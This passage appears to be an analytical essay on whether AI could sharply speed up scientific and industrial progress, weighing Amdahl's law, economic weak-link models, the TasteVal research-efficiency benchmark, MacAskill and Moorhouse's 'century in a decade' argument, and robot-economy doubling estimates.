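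AI companies hold much of the best evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

A rough estimate from public data is that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability in AI models, has made AI research about 9 percent more productive. In the model behind this estimate, the figure would have to reach 15 percent for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The 9 percent relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and there are signs that the true figure has been rising. The hindsight exercise can show little about this feedback, in which AI progress speeds up AI research, because the agent's memories of the future don't improve as the host society advances.

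### Steps that do not speed up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. On the book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they use a shopping trip to explain why faster thinking does not necessarily speed up progress by the same factor. The trip takes three hours, including two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip then takes 1.2 hours, so it is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

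In general, if a share *p* of a job speeds up by a factor *s*,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If a drug takes ten years to develop and human trials take six of those years, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need six years. A hindsight agent could skip many of the trials because it already knows which drugs work, so its speed is a poor guide to the AI's.

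Economists have a similar idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i* and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below 1, so that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total finite. If σ is exactly ½, the formula becomes

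1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …,

which is the shopping trip again, since each task adds its own time to the total. The slow tasks are what Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Computers are a familiar example. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, without making anyone 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which hypothesis to test, as Jones adds.

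Jones and Tonetti use American data to project two futures. If AI continues the general pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last of the slow tasks, or weak links. The projections differ so much because growth in the model depends heavily on whether any of these tasks remain. The results are preliminary, and they rest on estimates of which tasks machines had taken over that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

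### Learning more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the shopping trip is a fair picture of research, because a clever researcher would also find ways to shorten the hour spent choosing groceries. If that took half an hour instead, the trip would be 4.3 times faster than on horseback.

They suggest several ways to do this in science. With more thought, a researcher might find the answer in old observations or come up with a quicker test. The researcher could also run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, or build equipment that runs them faster. When a few possibilities remain, an engineer could sometimes build a device that works whichever is true.

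They also suggest replacing one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of nine tests will be right 98 percent of the time. But if all nine use mice, and mice react differently from people, they may all be wrong together, and adding more mouse tests would not replace a human trial.

The Human Genome Project is one of the main examples used to argue that people who keep working on a bottleneck can reduce it. The project was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Both facts support the claim, but the project saved only 13 percent of the planned time, and the researchers had to develop the better equipment first.

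Their other main example is general relativity, which they say took eight years to test on new data without holding up science. Careful thinkers could already see that it was right, because it explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight, to the 1919 eclipse. His 1911 figure was half the correct one, and he corrected it only when he completed the theory in 1915. Waiting did little harm, but only four of the eight years came after the theory was complete.

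Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. That is true, but physicists in 1915 would have had to develop the rockets first. The example shows how much faster experiments can go once the right equipment exists, and a future AI would have that advantage over an agent in the past.

### A measurement of experimental skill

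In AI research, it is now possible to measure how much a researcher learns from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

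The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best experts, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied greatly between tasks. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a laboratory that spent as much on the model as on an expert might get better results.

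Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and kept them secret, so the models couldn't already know the answers. The result therefore directly measures an effect that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, that a clever system can get more from each experiment. Research would not necessarily go 2.3 times faster. If experiments take up 60 percent of a project's time and nothing else changes, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

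The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So their speed at matching a given result has improved much faster than the best result has.

The tasks were also much tidier than most research, since each used a single chip and had a clear problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts did have the scores.

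None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new component. But none of the experts' did either, so the tasks may have given little opportunity for invention. The strongest experts had one clear advantage. They first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

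Jaffe and Sherburn ran a related test that comes closer to measuring the value of hindsight. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already run, using only the description and the results of earlier attempts. On their scale, repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21 because the results vary by chance. The trend for new models is now about halfway between the two. A hindsight agent who remembered the results would have no error, so models are still far from replacing experiments with predictions, even on these short tasks.

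TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Researchers at Anthropic built a partial test of this from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. *TASTE* reports that models did worse than people. However, the researchers had discussed their choices with one another, which the models could not do, and people agreed more often than chance only after the discussion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

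### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

To show what a tenfold speed-up would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the decade after 1925. The first atomic test comes early in 1927, about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Since people would not think ten times faster, they also offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

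Both versions of the exercise assume the speed-up in order to explore whether people could cope with it, so they are not evidence that the speed-up is possible. An agent who brought the design of the atomic bomb to 1926 would still have needed people to build the reactors and uranium plants in 200 days.

The case for the speed-up rests on a calculation about research effort. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in total research effort, or almost a doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Their cautious projection is that AI research effort would grow about ten million-fold in the decade after it matched human effort, a thousand times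 more than they need. (Another passage gives ten billion-fold.)

The main question is whether extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. If it can, a tenfold allowance may be enough. If it can't, then by Amdahl's law a field can go ten times faster only if the steps that don't speed up took at most a tenth of its original time. In AI research, computing power might be the scarce input. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes the objection that once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as possible, its progress will slow unless it gets more computing power.

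MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress matters more than the slowest field. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine did not advance at all. Researchers could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments. This is a reasonable answer for progress as a whole, but it is less useful for predicting when a particular medicine will be ready.

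There is little good evidence to settle the question. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Erdil on his podcast, cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. This suggests that thought can replace a lot of computing. Erdil objected that a researcher who lost compute would still benefit from everyone else's experiments, so the survey is weak evidence about what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its compute. Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu noted that companies rarely increase one input enormously while holding the others fixed, which is what a proper test would require.

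Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that a shortage of good reasoning is the main limit on progress. They think invention and industrial growth happen together. Thomas Edison had to find a filament that lasted, and then build power stations because homes had no electricity. Nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panels of 2025, because engineers worked it out partly by making and selling earlier panels. A hindsight agent could have supplied that design, but a future AI would have to develop the solar panels of 2045 for itself. Erdil and Besiroglu still expect AI to bring economic growth of around 30 percent a year, because it would add workers as well as ideas.

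### How fast robot-built industry could double

Robots that build robots would remove many of the limits on physical work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines might build much faster.

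Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot economy in two ways. American manufacturers take about two years to produce goods worth as much as their own plant and machinery, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Alternatively, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories, and of building them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour might bring it back to about one year.

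Both estimates are rough. The first treats all factory output as if it could become more factories, although much of it is food and other consumer goods. The appendix also ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years". Even so, a robot workforce that doubled every year would grow far faster than a workforce of machinists, which would double every 4.4 years if each machinist trained two apprentices every seven years.

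Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings and the first takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. After just under six years there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take less than six days. If the first doubling took three years instead, the same growth would take almost 18 years.

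Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest, as an upper limit, that robots might eventually do so in days or weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but animals, unlike robots, don't need steel or computer chips to reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-growing kind of equipment could hold back everything else.

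### Working out how hard a technology is

The research group Epoch AI thinks that debates like these pay too little attention to the technologies themselves. Its *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a year or two after a population of superhuman AIs gets to work, it will probably have developed technology such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard those spacecraft would be to build. It also regards comparisons with fruit flies as weak evidence.

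Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, defining it exactly, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, in which the researcher Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

People also foresaw technologies correctly before AI existed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it selected these cases to make its point and that failed predictions might look much worse.

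Such estimates can give a lower bound on what a superhuman system could do, even if they don't predict exactly what it would do. If a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could build a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. We would learn less from a negative answer, since smarter AIs might find a route that the analysts missed.
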